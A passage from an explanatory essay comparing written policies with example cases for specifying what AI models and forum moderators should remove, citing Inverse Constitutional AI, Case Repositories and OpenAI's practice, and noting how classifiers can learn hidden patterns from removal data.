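Moderators could look for such a gap on their own forum. Suppose the written policy forbids 40 out of 100 posts, and the moderators removed 32, including two that the policy allows. Ten posts that broke the rule therefore stayed up. If the 10 have nothing in common, the moderators probably missed them. If eight are private sales of bicycles and sofas, the moderators may have stopped enforcing that part of the rule. A classifier trained on the removals would learn to leave private sales up, while a model that read the policy would remove them. Neither model could determine which result the moderators want.

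Researchers have also tried to recover whole sets of rules from people's judgments. Findeis and colleagues (2024) call this *Inverse Constitutional AI*. They start with pairs of answers and a record of which one people preferred. A language model proposes principles that might explain the choices. The program then groups similar principles and keeps the ones that best help a model reproduce the choices. Ellis's number-game program worked similarly.

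A set of principles can reproduce people's choices without being the reason for them. If the more accurate answer in each pair was also longer, "prefer the accurate answer" and "prefer the longer answer" would fit the choices equally well. Researchers would need pairs in which the longer answer is less accurate to tell which principle people followed. If "prefer the longer answer" explains most of the choices, that finding can still be useful, because developers can correct the problem before they train a model on the data.

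Another approach is to keep the cases and use them as precedents. *Case Repositories* (Feng et al., 2023) proposes collecting questions that people might ask an AI system and asking experts which features of a question matter. A language model then varies those features, and members of the public judge the results. The variations can show where people's verdicts change, as the bicycle and the charity run did. OpenAI makes a similar comparison with law, where a written constitution can't anticipate every case and needs later rulings to interpret it.

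Supporters of written rules can point out that people can debate a rule before anyone applies it. OpenAI reports that its staff were pleasantly surprised by how often they agreed once they had written down the trade-offs precisely. Written rules also make unfairness easier to notice. Members would object immediately if the forum announced that it would remove posts by people with foreign names. But if moderators just removed such posts more often, people might not notice the pattern among 10,000 removals, and a classifier trained on those removals would learn it.

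Supporters of examples can reply that people often recognize a violation more reliably than they can define one. An experienced moderator may spot an advertisement disguised as friendly advice without being able to explain how. OpenAI likewise uses examples to convey tone and style, which it finds difficult to describe in prose. Examples also let people agree on a verdict when they disagree about the reason. Ten moderators might all remove the disguised advertisement, five because it was dishonest and five because it was selling something. They could add it to a list of examples without settling on a reason, but the list would not show a model whether to remove an honest advertisement or a dishonest post that sells nothing.
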